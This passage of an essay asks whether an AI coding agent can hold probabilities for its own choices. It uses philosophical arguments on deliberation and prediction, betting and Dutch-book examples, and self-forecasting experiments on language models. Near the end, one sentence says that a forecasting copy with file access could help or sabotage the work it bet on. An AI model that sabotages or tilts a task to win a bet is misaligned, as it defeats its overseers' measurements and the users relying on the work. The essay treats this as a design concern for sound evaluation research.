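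At large stakes the 4 dollars hardly matter, so the highest price the agent will pay per dollar of stake is close to *q*. But *q* is the probability that the agent starts with the largest table given that it has bet on doing so. The engineer wanted the probability on an ordinary afternoon without a bet, when the agent would rather start with the small tables.

### Offers that change the probability

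Rabinowicz also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require certainty. With no bet on offer, the agent will probably start with the small tables, and it gives starting with the largest table a probability of, say, 0.10. Then someone offers it a bet that it will start with the largest table, with a net gain well above 4 dollars. The agent thinks if it bought the bet, it would probably start with the largest table and win. It therefore thinks it will probably buy the bet.

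Suppose the agent has a 0.90 probability of buying the bet. If it buys, the probability that it starts with the largest table is 0.95, and if it doesn't, that probability is still 0.10. The overall probability that it starts with the largest table is now 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865, up from 0.10, even though the agent hasn't accepted the bet yet.

A betting rate is supposed to be a standing disposition, the way an agent would respond to a bet if offered one, so its value can't depend on whether a bet is actually offered. The engineer therefore can't measure the 0.10 by offering a bet, because the offer changes it.

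Something similar happened on 30 October 2025, during a quarterly results call held by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes an 84,000-dollar market on which words would come up during the call. The bets were traded on Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet on events. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following this market and wanted "to add here the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3", according to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

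A trader who had studied earlier calls might have had an excellent estimate of how often "Web3" comes up when nobody is betting on it, but that estimate was no use once Armstrong knew about the market. Armstrong could safely have paid 99 cents for a contract worth a dollar if he said the word, or bought the opposite contract at the same price and kept quiet. Neither price would have shown how likely he had been, before he saw the market, to say it. The US regulator has since warned that contracts settled by the action of one person or a small group may carry a higher risk of manipulation, as JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports.

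Rabinowicz objects that the argument about offers proves too much, because it also applies to actions the agent will choose between only later, such as whether to run the full check at 5 pm. If someone offers the agent a bet at noon that it will run the check, the agent gains a new reason to run it, so the offer immediately raises the probability that it will. Suppose the agent's probability of running the check is 0.865 overall, 0.95 if it buys the bet and 0.10 if it doesn't. It can then calculate that its probability of buying the bet is (0.865 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.90. But the agent is deciding now whether to buy the bet, so anyone who denies that agents have probabilities for their present options would also have to deny them probabilities for their future actions.

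Few philosophers want to extend the denial to later choices, since people rely on predictions of those choices whenever they make plans. Spohn considered this wider denial and later gave it up. Hájek similarly objects in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that Spohn's original argument would apply equally to future acts, because it never mentions that the person is still deliberating.

This objection is serious for someone who wants to show that the probabilities don't exist. For an engineer who only wants to know whether to trust the prices, it extends the warning to bets on later actions. At noon, the price of a bet on the 5 pm check is no better a guide to the agent's probability than the price of a bet on the table the agent is about to copy. Rabinowicz considers imaginary bets that the agent forgets as soon as it makes them, which might allow betting rates for later actions. He still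 accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are deciding between. He thinks the mistake is to identify probabilities with betting rates.

### Levi's four options

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, treats the bet and the action as a single decision. Suppose that starting with the small tables is worth 10 dollars to the coding agent and starting with the largest is worth 6. This time the bet is on the action it prefers. It pays 15 dollars if the agent starts with the small tables, and it costs *C*. The agent has four options, with these values:

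| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the small tables | 10 + 15 − *C* | 10 |
| Start with the largest table | 6 − *C* | 6 |

If *C* is below 15 dollars, the agent does best by buying the bet and starting with the small tables. At 15 dollars, buying is as good as refusing if the agent starts with the small tables. The agent will therefore pay any price up to the full stake, so its betting rate for the small tables is 15/15 = 1. If its rates are coherent, its rate for the largest table is 0.

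The betting rate would be 1 however small the agent's preference, even if the small tables were better by only a cent. So if credences were betting rates, an agent with a faint preference would have to be certain, while still deciding, that it would act on that preference. Prices of 1 and 0 would also pass any Dutch book test, but the engineer would learn from them only which action the agent preferred.

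Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that the agent will accept the bet together with the action. The agent pays 15 dollars for a bet that returns at most 15 dollars, so it can't gain anything, and it loses the 15 dollars if it starts with the largest table. If it has any doubt about what it will do, it should refuse the bet when considering it alone. Rabinowicz compares the agent to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate. The motorist may also be willing just to swerve, but he won't accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve.

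Levi answers that his example leaves no room for this doubt. The agent controls both the bet and the action, so if it chooses the package, it gets the package. To consider the bet alone, it would have to stop deciding and treat its own conduct as outside its control. Levi accepts that it can have a probability in that situation, but says that it is no longer deliberating. He also denies that an action has a single betting rate, independent of the context in which someone offers the bet.

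Which of them is right about the price depends on how the agent trades. If it can buy the bet and start copying in a single step, it has no reason to refuse a price just below the full stake. If it has to buy first and decide afterwards, it may doubt that it will copy, which will lower the price it is willing to pay. An engineer would need to know which of these the agent assumed to interpret its answer.

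The two philosophers agree on the point that matters for testing. Levi says that the betting rate of someone choosing between two actions "does not reveal a degree of belief" about which action they will take. He always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide. He wants to keep that assumption and give up credences for options, because he sees no use for a probability that can't help determine the value of bets and other choices.

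Hájek instead gives up the link between betting prices and credences. His example is a million-dollar bet on falling asleep, which he imagines would keep him awake, pounding his pillow at 5 am. This doesn't show that he has no credence about falling asleep tonight, when there is no such bet, because the bet changes what he has a credence about. Joyce's *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) likewise traces Levi's conclusion to a flawed model of how to measure belief.

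The error can go in either direction. Armstrong's knowledge of the market made him more likely to say the words, whereas a large prize for sleeping makes sleep less likely. So an engineer can't correct for the effect of a bet by always adjusting the price in the same direction.

### Prices when effort affects the result

Spohn and Levi were concerned with actions that a person can simply choose to take. Prices also go wrong for finishing by 6 pm, which the agent controls only in part, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent can work in three ways:

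| What the agent does | Chance of finishing by 6 pm | Cost to the agent in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard work | 0.90 | 2 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the agent has no interest in finishing apart from the bet and does ordinary work by default. Its probability of finishing is therefore 0.50 when there is no bet.

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays a stake *S* if it finishes. With the bet, ordinary work is worth 0.50*S* to the agent and hard work is worth 0.90*S* − 2. Hard work is worth more when the extra 0.40*S* exceeds 2 dollars, that is, when the stake is above 5 dollars. The agent will pay at most the larger of the two values for the bet.

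| Stake | Value of the bet with ordinary work | Value of the bet with hard work | Highest buying price | Price per dollar of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 50 | 88 | 88 | 0.88 |

With a one-dollar stake, the price shows the correct probability. With a 100-dollar stake, the agent will pay 0.88 per dollar, and this price approaches 0.90 as the stake grows.

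The agent's probability of finishing is 0.50 without a bet and 0.90 with a 10-dollar bet. The 0.70 in the middle row isn't its probability in either case. It is 0.90 minus 0.20, the 2-dollar cost of hard work divided by the 10-dollar stake. An engineer who knew the cost could add the 0.20 back, but he would then get 0.90, which is the probability of finishing for an agent that has bet on finishing.

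The selling price is even further from the agent's probability of finishing. An agent that sells the bet receives the price and must pay out the stake if it finishes. It loses nothing by idling, which guarantees that it never pays. It will therefore sell a 100-dollar bet for one dollar, or for one cent, and then do no work. It would do the same with a one-dollar bet.

An agent with its own interest in finishing would be less extreme, but not by much when the stakes are high. Suppose finishing were worth 4 dollars to it. With no bet, it would still do ordinary work and expect to gain 0.50 × 4 = 2 dollars. Idling would lose it only those 2 dollars, so it would sell a 100-dollar bet on finishing for anything above 2 dollars and then idle.

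Measuring a probability with bets normally requires that the highest price at which someone will buy a bet equal the lowest price at which they will sell it. Rabinowicz states this assumption explicitly. In the example, the agent will pay up to 88 dollars for a 100-dollar bet and will sell the same bet for almost nothing, so it will gladly take either side at any price in between.

It is still equally willing to buy or sell at only one price, 44 dollars. At that price, it expects to make 44 dollars either by buying and working hard or by selling and idling. Its betting rate, by the usual definition, is therefore 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.35 for a stake of 10 dollars and 0.25 for a stake of one dollar. None of these is its probability of finishing without a bet. Even the rate for the one-dollar stake is only half that probability, although that stake gave the right buying price.

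One might keep the connection between belief and betting by letting the belief itself vary. In *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, Armendt (2018) suggests that a single state of belief may have several fair betting rates, and that the stakes determine which rate measures its strength at a given time. He thinks beliefs about one's own actions during a long deliberation are a natural place to look for such states.

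The effort example has a simpler explanation. The agent's opinion about each way of working stays the same: idling never succeeds, ordinary work succeeds half the time and hard work succeeds nine times in ten. Only its choice of work changes. Armendt also asks whether making a bet ever makes someone more confident of winning it. This agent does become more confident, with good reason, because it will work harder.

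### The false alarm

Suppose the engineer asks for the two prices in separate sessions. In one, the agent says it would pay up to 88 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on finishing. In the other, it says it would sell such a bet for 1 dollar. The engineer then does the bookmaker's arithmetic:

| What happens | Bet on finishing, bought for 88 | Bet on finishing, sold for 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes by 6 pm | +12 | −99 | −87 |
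| Does not finish by 6 pm | −88 | +1 | −87 |

This looks like a large Dutch book. The loss is $87 on stakes of $200, or $0.435 per dollar staked, which is more than double the highest average that Andrews and Sarkar found among 15 language models.

The alarm is false, because the agent's probabilities are consistent. Its probability of finishing is 0, 0.50 or 0.90, depending on which of the three ways it works, and 0.50 when there is no bet. Its two prices belong to different plans for the afternoon, and it can follow only one of them. It would pay 88 dollars because it would then work hard, and it would accept 1 dollar because it would then idle.

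A bookmaker who tried to collect the 87 dollars would fail. Once the agent has bought the bet for 88 dollars, it plans to work hard, which makes the bet worth 88 dollars to it, so it won't sell the bet back for 1 dollar. If the agent has sold the bet first, it plans to idle, so the bet will never pay out and the agent won't pay even a cent to buy it back. If the bookmaker proposes both trades together, the agent sees that it would lose 87 dollars whatever it did, and it refuses.

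The agent refuses the pair of bets because taking either one changes what it will do, and so changes the value of the other. It would refuse however much money it had, whereas the man who needed two dollars for the bus refused his pair only because he couldn't afford to lose both.

Rabinowicz gave an extreme example of the same problem. He imagined two equally good actions and an agent that may bet on either one but not on both. By reasoning like Levi's, the agent would pay the full stake for a bet on either action, and would then perform that action. Its betting rate for each would be 1, although it can perform only one of them. Rabinowicz presented this as an incoherent result of Levi's argument. Levi replied that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets. That is true, but the agent was never allowed to buy both, and adding its two prices together assumes that it was.

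Levi had already used a defence of this kind elsewhere. As Hájek recounts, some philosophers argue that people who update their beliefs in the wrong way will accept a series of bets that each seem fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. Levi objected that such people would see the loss coming and decline some of the bets. Hájek points out that anyone who makes this objection no longer equates credences with the rates at which people will bet.

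The coding agent can't use this defence for the probabilities it gave earlier, 0.70 for finishing and 0.45 for not finishing. Both were about the same afternoon and no bet was on offer, so a change of plan can't explain why they add up to 1.15.

The engineer can check whether a pair of conflicting prices is a false alarm by asking the agent what it would do after each trade and how likely it would then be to finish. In the effort example, the agent would answer "work hard" and 0.90 if it bought the bet, and "idle" and 0 if it sold the bet. These answers explain both prices, since 0.90 × 100 − 2 = 88 and a bet that can't pay out is worth nothing. If the agent instead said it would do ordinary work in either case, both prices should be 50 dollars, and prices of 88 and 1 would be truly inconsistent.

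An agent with coherent beliefs could lose the 87 dollars in one situation, where a company runs several copies of it with access to the same account. One copy might buy the bet while another sold it, neither knowing about the other's trade, and the company would lose the money whether or not the database was ready by 6 pm. The copies would need a shared record of their trades. Correcting their probabilities wouldn't help, because there is nothing wrong with those probabilities.

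## Whether a system that is still deciding can have a probability for what it will do

Betting prices are a poor guide to what an agent expects to do, so the engineer may prefer to ask it. The meaning of the answer depends on when he asks. Before the agent considers a choice, it can forecast what it will choose, and after it has chosen, it can report what it intends to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it can have a probability for a choice it is still making.

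Suppose the coding agent gets a batch of bug reports every day at noon. Today it has to decide whether to try to finish the database move by the 6 pm deadline or deal with the bugs first. Its chance of finishing the move on time is 0.90 if it tries and 0.10 if it doesn't.

### Asking before, during and after the decision

In *Heart of DARCness*, the philosophers Liu and Price (2019) describe a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the owner asks him whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast the next day. If he says yes to the first question, he has placed an order, and she can charge him for the toast even if he doesn't eat it. His answer to the second question is only a forecast. If he keeps forecasting toast and then not ordering it, she has some reason to complain, but she can't charge him.

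After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question is odd because he has just been asked to decide, and his decision will answer it.

The engineer could ask the coding agent how likely it is to try for the deadline at any of these stages:

| When he asks | Possible answer | What the answer is | What would count against it |
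|---|---|---|---|
| At 11 am, before the agent considers the matter | 0.75 | A forecast | Over many such days, it tries much more or less often than 75 per cent of the time |
| At noon, while it weighs the deadline against the bugs | 0.60 | Disputed | Depends on what the answer is |
| At 12:05, after it has decided to try | 0.98 | A report of intention, with some allowance for interruptions | It drops the plan for no good reason |

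*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) separates forecasts from decisions by the reasons behind them. A player may predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it, and either way she expects to lose. Her prediction rests on evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while her decision rests on whatever she thinks makes losing worthwhile. If the agent says 0.98 because it tried on 49 of the last 50 such afternoons, it is forecasting. If it says 0.98 because a client needs the database tonight, it is giving a reason to try. A language model's explanation is only a clue to whether it is forecasting or deciding, because the explanation it writes may not be what produced its number.

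Asking early doesn't guarantee a forecast either, since the question may prompt the agent to decide immediately. The engineer can reduce this risk by asking how often agents in its position try to meet such deadlines.

### Levi's and Spohn's arguments against such probabilities

Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it doesn't give them probabilities at all. An answer of 0.60 at noon is compatible with only the weak thesis. Under both theses, other people can still predict the choice.

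Levi words the weak thesis slightly differently, as the claim that the agent must regard every option as a serious possibility. Something can be a serious possibility even if its probability is 0. For example, if someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, although the probability of that is 0.

Levi's main argument for the strong thesis starts from the previous section's result about prices. Suppose the agent prefers to try for the deadline. If its credences were betting rates, it would have to be certain that it would try. By the weak thesis, dealing with the bugs first would then no longer be an option, because the agent would be certain not to do it. Trying would be the only option left, so the advice to choose the best option would exclude nothing. The same would happen in every decision. Levi thinks that principles of rational choice must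 sometimes rule out something the agent could do, so he concludes that a deciding agent should not have probabilities for its options. He accepts that someone could keep the probabilities without contradiction, but those principles would then never rule anything out.

Hájek objects to several steps. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, because its evidence about its own rationality is never conclusive. Even if it were certain that it would choose the best option, it might not yet know which option that was, and finding out is often the point of deliberating. He also denies that an option becomes unavailable when the agent is certain it won't choose it. For example, a diner who is certain that he will order red wine can still order white.

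Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once. But Hájek points out that such an agent has nothing to deliberate about. No coding agent is ideally rational. It may need thousands of words of reasoning to compare the deadline with the bugs, and it sometimes gets the comparison wrong. So Levi's argument gives the engineer little reason to think the agent can't have a probability of 0.60.

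Levi allows that a deliberating agent could have such probabilities, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn similarly argued that they play no part in decisions, so he saw no sense in attributing them to a decision maker. Suppose finishing on time is worth 100 dollars to the agent and dealing with the bugs first is worth 30 in itself. Trying is then worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 dollars, and dealing with the bugs first is worth 0.10 × 100 + 30 = 40 dollars in total. The agent should try, and the calculation doesn't use the probability that it will.

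Rabinowicz gives three replies. First, a useless probability may still be harmless. If the agent had good evidence at 11 am for a forecast of 0.75, starting to deliberate at noon doesn't undermine that evidence, so it is unclear why the agent should lose the forecast. Second, the probabilities can save effort, since an agent needn't spend long considering an unattractive option that it is very unlikely to take. Third, they help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death, who predicts people's choices well, is waiting in the one he will choose. As he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so the other city looks better and he starts to lean back.

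Spohn answered that the last two replies wrongly treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate. But Hájek notes that some decision theorists model deliberation as a series of changes in an agent's probabilities for its options, ending when these probabilities stop changing. He adds that something can exist without influencing a decision. For example, a person may prefer one event to another even when he can affect neither.

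Spohn's argument doesn't consider the people who rely on the agent. A manager deciding at noon whether to book a standby engineer needs to know how likely the agent is to attempt the task, even if the agent has no use for that probability.

### Gaps, transparency and two dice-driven agents

Hájek also objects that the strong thesis makes probabilities disappear and reappear for no good reason. The agent would have a forecast of 0.75 at 11 am, no probability while deliberating at noon, and a probability near 1 at 12:05. On the standard Bayesian account, credences change only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about what one will do.

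Liu and Price reply that anything that takes time to update has such gaps. For example, a satnav shows no route while it recalculates. In another of their examples, the detective Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors, because she no longer stands by that figure and hasn't yet replaced it. An engineer who copies a probability from the middle of an agent's reasoning may be making the same mistake.

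One could say that Marple still has her old credence and has just marked it as out of date. Liu and Price don't object, since they think the dispute is largely about what to call a credence. They are more interested in how a system is built, which they illustrate with two imaginary agents that choose at random.

Partial Dice Head tosses a coin inside itself and moves left on heads and right on tails. It can think about the result during the toss, so if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of 0.50 that it will move left. Total Dice Head has no coin. It unplugs and tosses its whole processor, which a small module then plugs back in. During the toss it can't consider any evidence, so it has no credence about which way it will go. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention in this way, the strong thesis is true of people, but only because of how they happen to work.

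Liu and Price think there is also a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who wonders whether she believes it is raining normally considers whether it is raining, rather than examining her own mind. Moran calls this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the weather. In the same way, someone who is still deciding and wonders what she will do considers what would be best to do. So if someone asks the guest "Do you expect to order toast today?" while he is choosing his breakfast, they are asking him again whether he wants toast.

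Hájek raises the puzzle of why onlookers may have a probability for what an agent will do while the agent, which usually has better evidence, may not. Liu and Price answer that the agent can find out in a way nobody else can, by deciding, and that while it is deciding it doesn't treat its own behaviour as something to predict from evidence.

A phone in the guest's pocket could still use his past orders to calculate how likely he is to order toast. Liu and Price don't count the phone as part of him, because it isn't responsible for his choice, but they accept that someone else might count the guest and phone together as one extended agent. Rabinowicz considers a similar arrangement within a single mind, where the part that forecasts keeps its probability and the part that chooses has no access to it. A company could build a coding agent this way, with a separate program that forecasts the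 agent's choices. The company would then have its forecast at noon whether or not it counted that program as part of the agent.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs and certainty about one's own choice

Joyce thinks that deliberation requires probabilities for one's own actions, a view that Liu and Price (2019) discuss at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He holds that an intention is partly a belief that one will act, and that such a belief tends to make itself true. As the agent deliberates, its confidence that it will decide to try rises when trying looks attractive and falls when it doesn't, and it has usually decided by the time it is certain.

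Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent that considers itself free may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Suppose the coding agent has tried for the deadline on only 30 of the last 100 such afternoons. At noon today, trying looks like a much better choice, and the agent gives a probability of 0.90 that it will try. On Joyce's account, this probability may be legitimate even though the agent ignored its own record.

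Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Both think that an agent that is still deciding doesn't base its expectations on its past behaviour. Joyce calls the agent's growing intention a belief, whereas Levi uses the word "predict" only for conclusions from evidence. Ramsey made the same distinction in 1929, when he described one's own present action as "something it is within our power to make true or false" rather than a truth to discover.

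Liu and Price also question how much the self-fulfilling nature of decisions explains. They imagine a coin with a statement on each face that the coin has landed with that face up. The statement on top is always true, but people can still have evidence before the toss about which one it will be. The agent's record of 30 in 100 is such evidence, and an engineer who wants a forecast should weigh it heavily, even if the agent may set it aside.

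Hieronymi's argument also counts against the weak thesis. Suppose a woman's best friend is sure that she will decide to adopt a child, and she trusts the friend's judgment completely. She may be certain that she will adopt before she sees the reasons as decisive, and she still has to decide. In a more fanciful example, a man pays neuroscientists to ensure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, still confident that they will change his mind, and at 7:30 he decides to go after all.

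According to Hieronymi, a decision is pointless when it can't affect the outcome, whether or not the outcome is certain. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness may be quite uncertain about the future, but she has nothing to decide if nothing she does changes that chance. The adoption is certain but still depends on the woman's decision. Levi would presumably say that the woman no longer has a choice in his sense, but his sense is narrower than the one that matters to an engineer, who wants to know what the agent is able to do.

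In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for what it will do, but thinks they should affect the agent differently from an onlooker. She compares two people who each have a 30 per cent chance of running a marathon. One needs to win a place in a lottery, and the other has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the second person would be wrong to treat her own persistence as a lottery, because it is up to her and giving up in advance could ensure that she fails. She can still use the figure to plan, much as a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange for support. An engineer predicting what an agent will do is in the bookmaker's position, while the agent is in the position of the second person.

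### From the choice to its result

An engineer might hope to avoid the dispute by asking only whether the agent will finish on time. But finishing depends on trying, so a forecast of the result contains information about the choice. If T is trying for the deadline and F is finishing by 6 pm, the probability axioms require that

P(F) = P(T) × P(F given T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(F given not T)

and therefore, as long as trying makes a difference to the chance of finishing,

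P(T) = [P(F) − P(F given not T)] / [P(F given T) − P(F given not T)].

If an agent gives finishing a probability of 0.90 if it tries, 0.10 if it doesn't, and 0.70 overall, its probability of trying must be (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. Stating the first three probabilities commits the agent to the fourth, even if it refuses to say how likely it is to try.

Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis therefore applies to every event whose probability depends on the agent's present options. Hájek considers this a serious drawback. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, then under the strong thesis he can't have a probability that she will worry. Liu and Price accept such consequences. If Miss Marple thinks a guilty butler would probably strike again, then while she is undecided about his guilt, her opinion about another murder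 is also unsettled.

The agent can't easily avoid this commitment by withholding one more number. If it gives 0.70 for finishing and 0.90 for finishing if it tries, its probability of trying can't be more than 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Rabinowicz also shows that conditional probabilities in both directions are enough to determine the unconditional ones. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.96 that it tried if it finishes, and 0.25 that it tried if it doesn't. Together with its probabilities of finishing if it tries (0.90) and if it doesn't (0.10), these again give a probability of trying of about 0.75.

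This gives the engineer a coherence check. With conditional probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, any probability of finishing above 0.90 or below 0.10 is incoherent, whatever the agent thinks it will do. If the agent says it is equally likely to try or not, its probability of finishing should be 0.50. The formula is less useful for estimating the probability of trying when trying makes little difference to the chance of finishing. If the conditional probabilities were 0.72 and 0.68, raising the probability of finishing from 0.70 to 0.71 would raise the implied probability of trying from 0.50 to 0.75, so rounding could explain the whole change.

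Under the strong thesis, the agent can still tell the engineer how likely it is to finish under each option. The engineer can then estimate for himself how likely the agent is to try. If it tried on 60 of the last 100 such afternoons, he can put its chance of finishing at 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58.

Some AI agent theorists would restrict probabilities further, to things an agent doesn't influence at all. The usual justifications for Bayesian probability assume that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes about them. Taken strictly, this restriction would rule out a forecast of F, the one engineers most want. But an event the agent partly controls can often be split into a part it controls and a part it doesn't. Here the agent controls whether it tries, and the network and the old server determine whether trying succeeds, so the agent could still give the 0.90 and the 0.10.

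### Agents whose output is sampled

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies in the same state can therefore make different choices. The engineer can save the agent's state at noon, run 100 copies from it and count how many try for the deadline. If 75 do, he can estimate the probability that this agent will try at 0.75, give or take 0.09.

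He can repeat the count from later points to see how the decision develops. Perhaps 75 of 100 copies try when they start as the bug reports arrive, 90 when they start halfway through the agent's reasoning, and 99 when they start just after it has written that it will begin the move. He can therefore make the count even while the agent is still deciding, which is the stage the philosophers dispute.

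A probability for what a system will do is reliable only for copies of the system that don't see that probability. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy and a man named Bob who does the opposite of whatever he hears he will probably do. The machine can predict Bob well as long as nobody tells him what it predicts.

A count of 75 in 100 doesn't show that the agent has a credence of 0.75. A fair coin lands heads half the time without having any credence about how it will land. Partial Dice Head and Total Dice Head could both move left half the time, but only Partial Dice Head has a credence about where it is going during the toss. The engineer can't tell which of the two a coding agent resembles just from how often it takes each action.

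The probability that the model calculates for a word such as "try" determines how often the model writes that word. This makes it more like an inclination than a forecast, though it may look like the credence he wants because it is a number inside the system. Even on Joyce's account, which counts a partial intention as a belief, the intention should rise and fall with how attractive the action looks, whereas the probability of a word can also change with the phrasing of the preceding sentence.

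A stated probability would be better evidence of a credence if it matched the counts in many different situations and changed when the counts did. It should also affect the agent's other decisions, such as whether to warn the standby engineer. Experiments on self-prediction mainly test whether the stated probabilities match the counts.

Asking the agent for a probability adds the question to the text it is working from, which may change what it does. The engineer can avoid this by asking a separate copy. That copy has no decision to make about the deadline, so even the strong thesis allows it to have a probability for what the original will do. But the copy may answer by imagining that it has the choice and then deciding. It would then report that single decision with great confidence, perhaps 0.95 for trying, when only 75 out of 100 copies would try.

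## Changing the bet so that it gives no reason to act differently

A separate copy that answers a question about the agent loses nothing by answering carelessly. A bet would penalize careless answers, but it can also give the working agent a reason to do the work differently. An engineer can try to remove this reason by shrinking the stake, keeping the bet secret from the working agent, hiding which side of the bet the agent will hold, or asking someone else for the price.

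### Small stakes

In the effort example, buying a bet makes the agent work hard only if the stake is above 5 dollars. With a smaller stake, it does ordinary work whether or not it has bet, so the price it will pay matches its probability of 0.50. In general, the stake must be less than the cost of working differently divided by the resulting change in the chance of winning. Hard work costs 2 dollars and raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.90, so the limit is 2/0.40 = 5 dollars.

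The engineer will rarely know the cost, but he can keep lowering the stake until the price per dollar stops changing. In the example, the price settles at 0.50 once the stake is below 5 dollars.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains prompts the engineer could adapt. In one, the model sees a contract's price and the net profit if the event happens, then gives a probability and decides whether to buy. A contract that costs 2 dollars and can make a net profit of 2 dollars breaks even at a probability of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. The engineer can find the highest price the model accepts by repeating the offer at different prices in fresh sessions. He should probably leave out the request for a probability, because a model that has just given one may simply choose the decision that matches it.

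Making the stakes small doesn't fix the selling price in this example. Without the bet, the agent is indifferent between idling and ordinary work, so selling even a one-cent bet on finishing is enough to make it idle.

An agent's probability of finishing is easier to measure if the agent has its own interest in finishing. If finishing is worth 4 dollars to it, it keeps doing ordinary work after buying a bet with a stake below 1 dollar or selling one with a stake below 4 dollars. It will buy or sell a 50-cent bet at 25 cents, so its betting rate is 0.50, which is correct.

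But if finishing is worth 5 dollars to the agent, ordinary work is worth 0.50 × 5 = 2.50 dollars and hard work is worth the same, 0.90 × 5 − 2 = 2.50 dollars. Buying any bet on finishing then makes hard work better, and selling one makes ordinary work better. So the agent will pay up to 0.90 per dollar of stake and sell for as little as 0.50, however small the stake. Small stakes help least when the agent is close to indifferent between two ways of working, which is also when the engineer most needs a forecast.

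Small stakes also don't help when the bet is on an action the agent is choosing now, because the agent in Levi's example will pay the full stake for a bet on the action it prefers, however small that stake is.

All this assumes that the agent cares about the bet, and language models may not. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough to predict about 94 per cent of further choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, translations and other pieces of writing, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked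 outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found that promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on 23 models, even though some of the eight tasks, such as sudoku, left plenty of room for improvement. Others, such as adding three numbers, left none.

Models do respond to payment in games where effort is an explicit choice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much costly effort to put in. The models' behaviour came closer to what economic theory predicts when they deliberated more. A coding agent's decision about whether to skip a slow check is arguably more like this game than like an essay competition.

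The wording of a bet may matter more than its size. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, judges preferred the work 77 per cent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. Even a one-cent bet could change the agent's work if it had a solemn introduction. The engineer can check by running copies of the agent with and without the bet and comparing how often they finish. He would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the completion rate from 0.50 to 0.60. If he finds that the agent ignores bets entirely, he needn't worry about the stake, but the bet also gives the agent no reason to name its price carefully.

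### A bet the working agent never learns of

Rabinowicz imagines offering the agent a bet with a warning that, if it accepts, it will forget the bet at once and hear of it again only after it has acted. The bet can't then influence the action, so the agent's price can match its probability. Rabinowicz admits that such bets are "pure creatures of fiction", but suggests in their defence that ordinary betting rates also depend on fictions, such as a bookmaker known to have no inside information. On this account, the device works only for actions chosen after the bet, because someone who decides on both at the same moment has no time to forget.

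An engineer can do something very similar in practice with software. He saves the agent's state at noon and makes two copies, one to name a price and one to do the work without being told about the bet. The stake can then be as large as he likes. In the effort example, the pricing copy should expect ordinary work from the other copy, so it should be willing to buy or sell a 100-dollar bet at 50 dollars. The timing problem also disappears, because the copy that takes the bet isn't the one that acts.

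Researchers already separate forecasts from work in this way, though without bets. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in a separate prompt. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent estimate the chance that another agent, built on the same model, would complete a software task. The estimating agent could read the files but couldn't change them or run any code. A pricing copy needs the same restriction, since if it could change the company's files, it could help or sabotage the work it had bet on.

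Removing the motive to act differently doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Before the work began, forecasting agents built on Gemini 3 Pro gave an average 99 per cent chance of success, but the working agents succeeded 22 per cent of the time.

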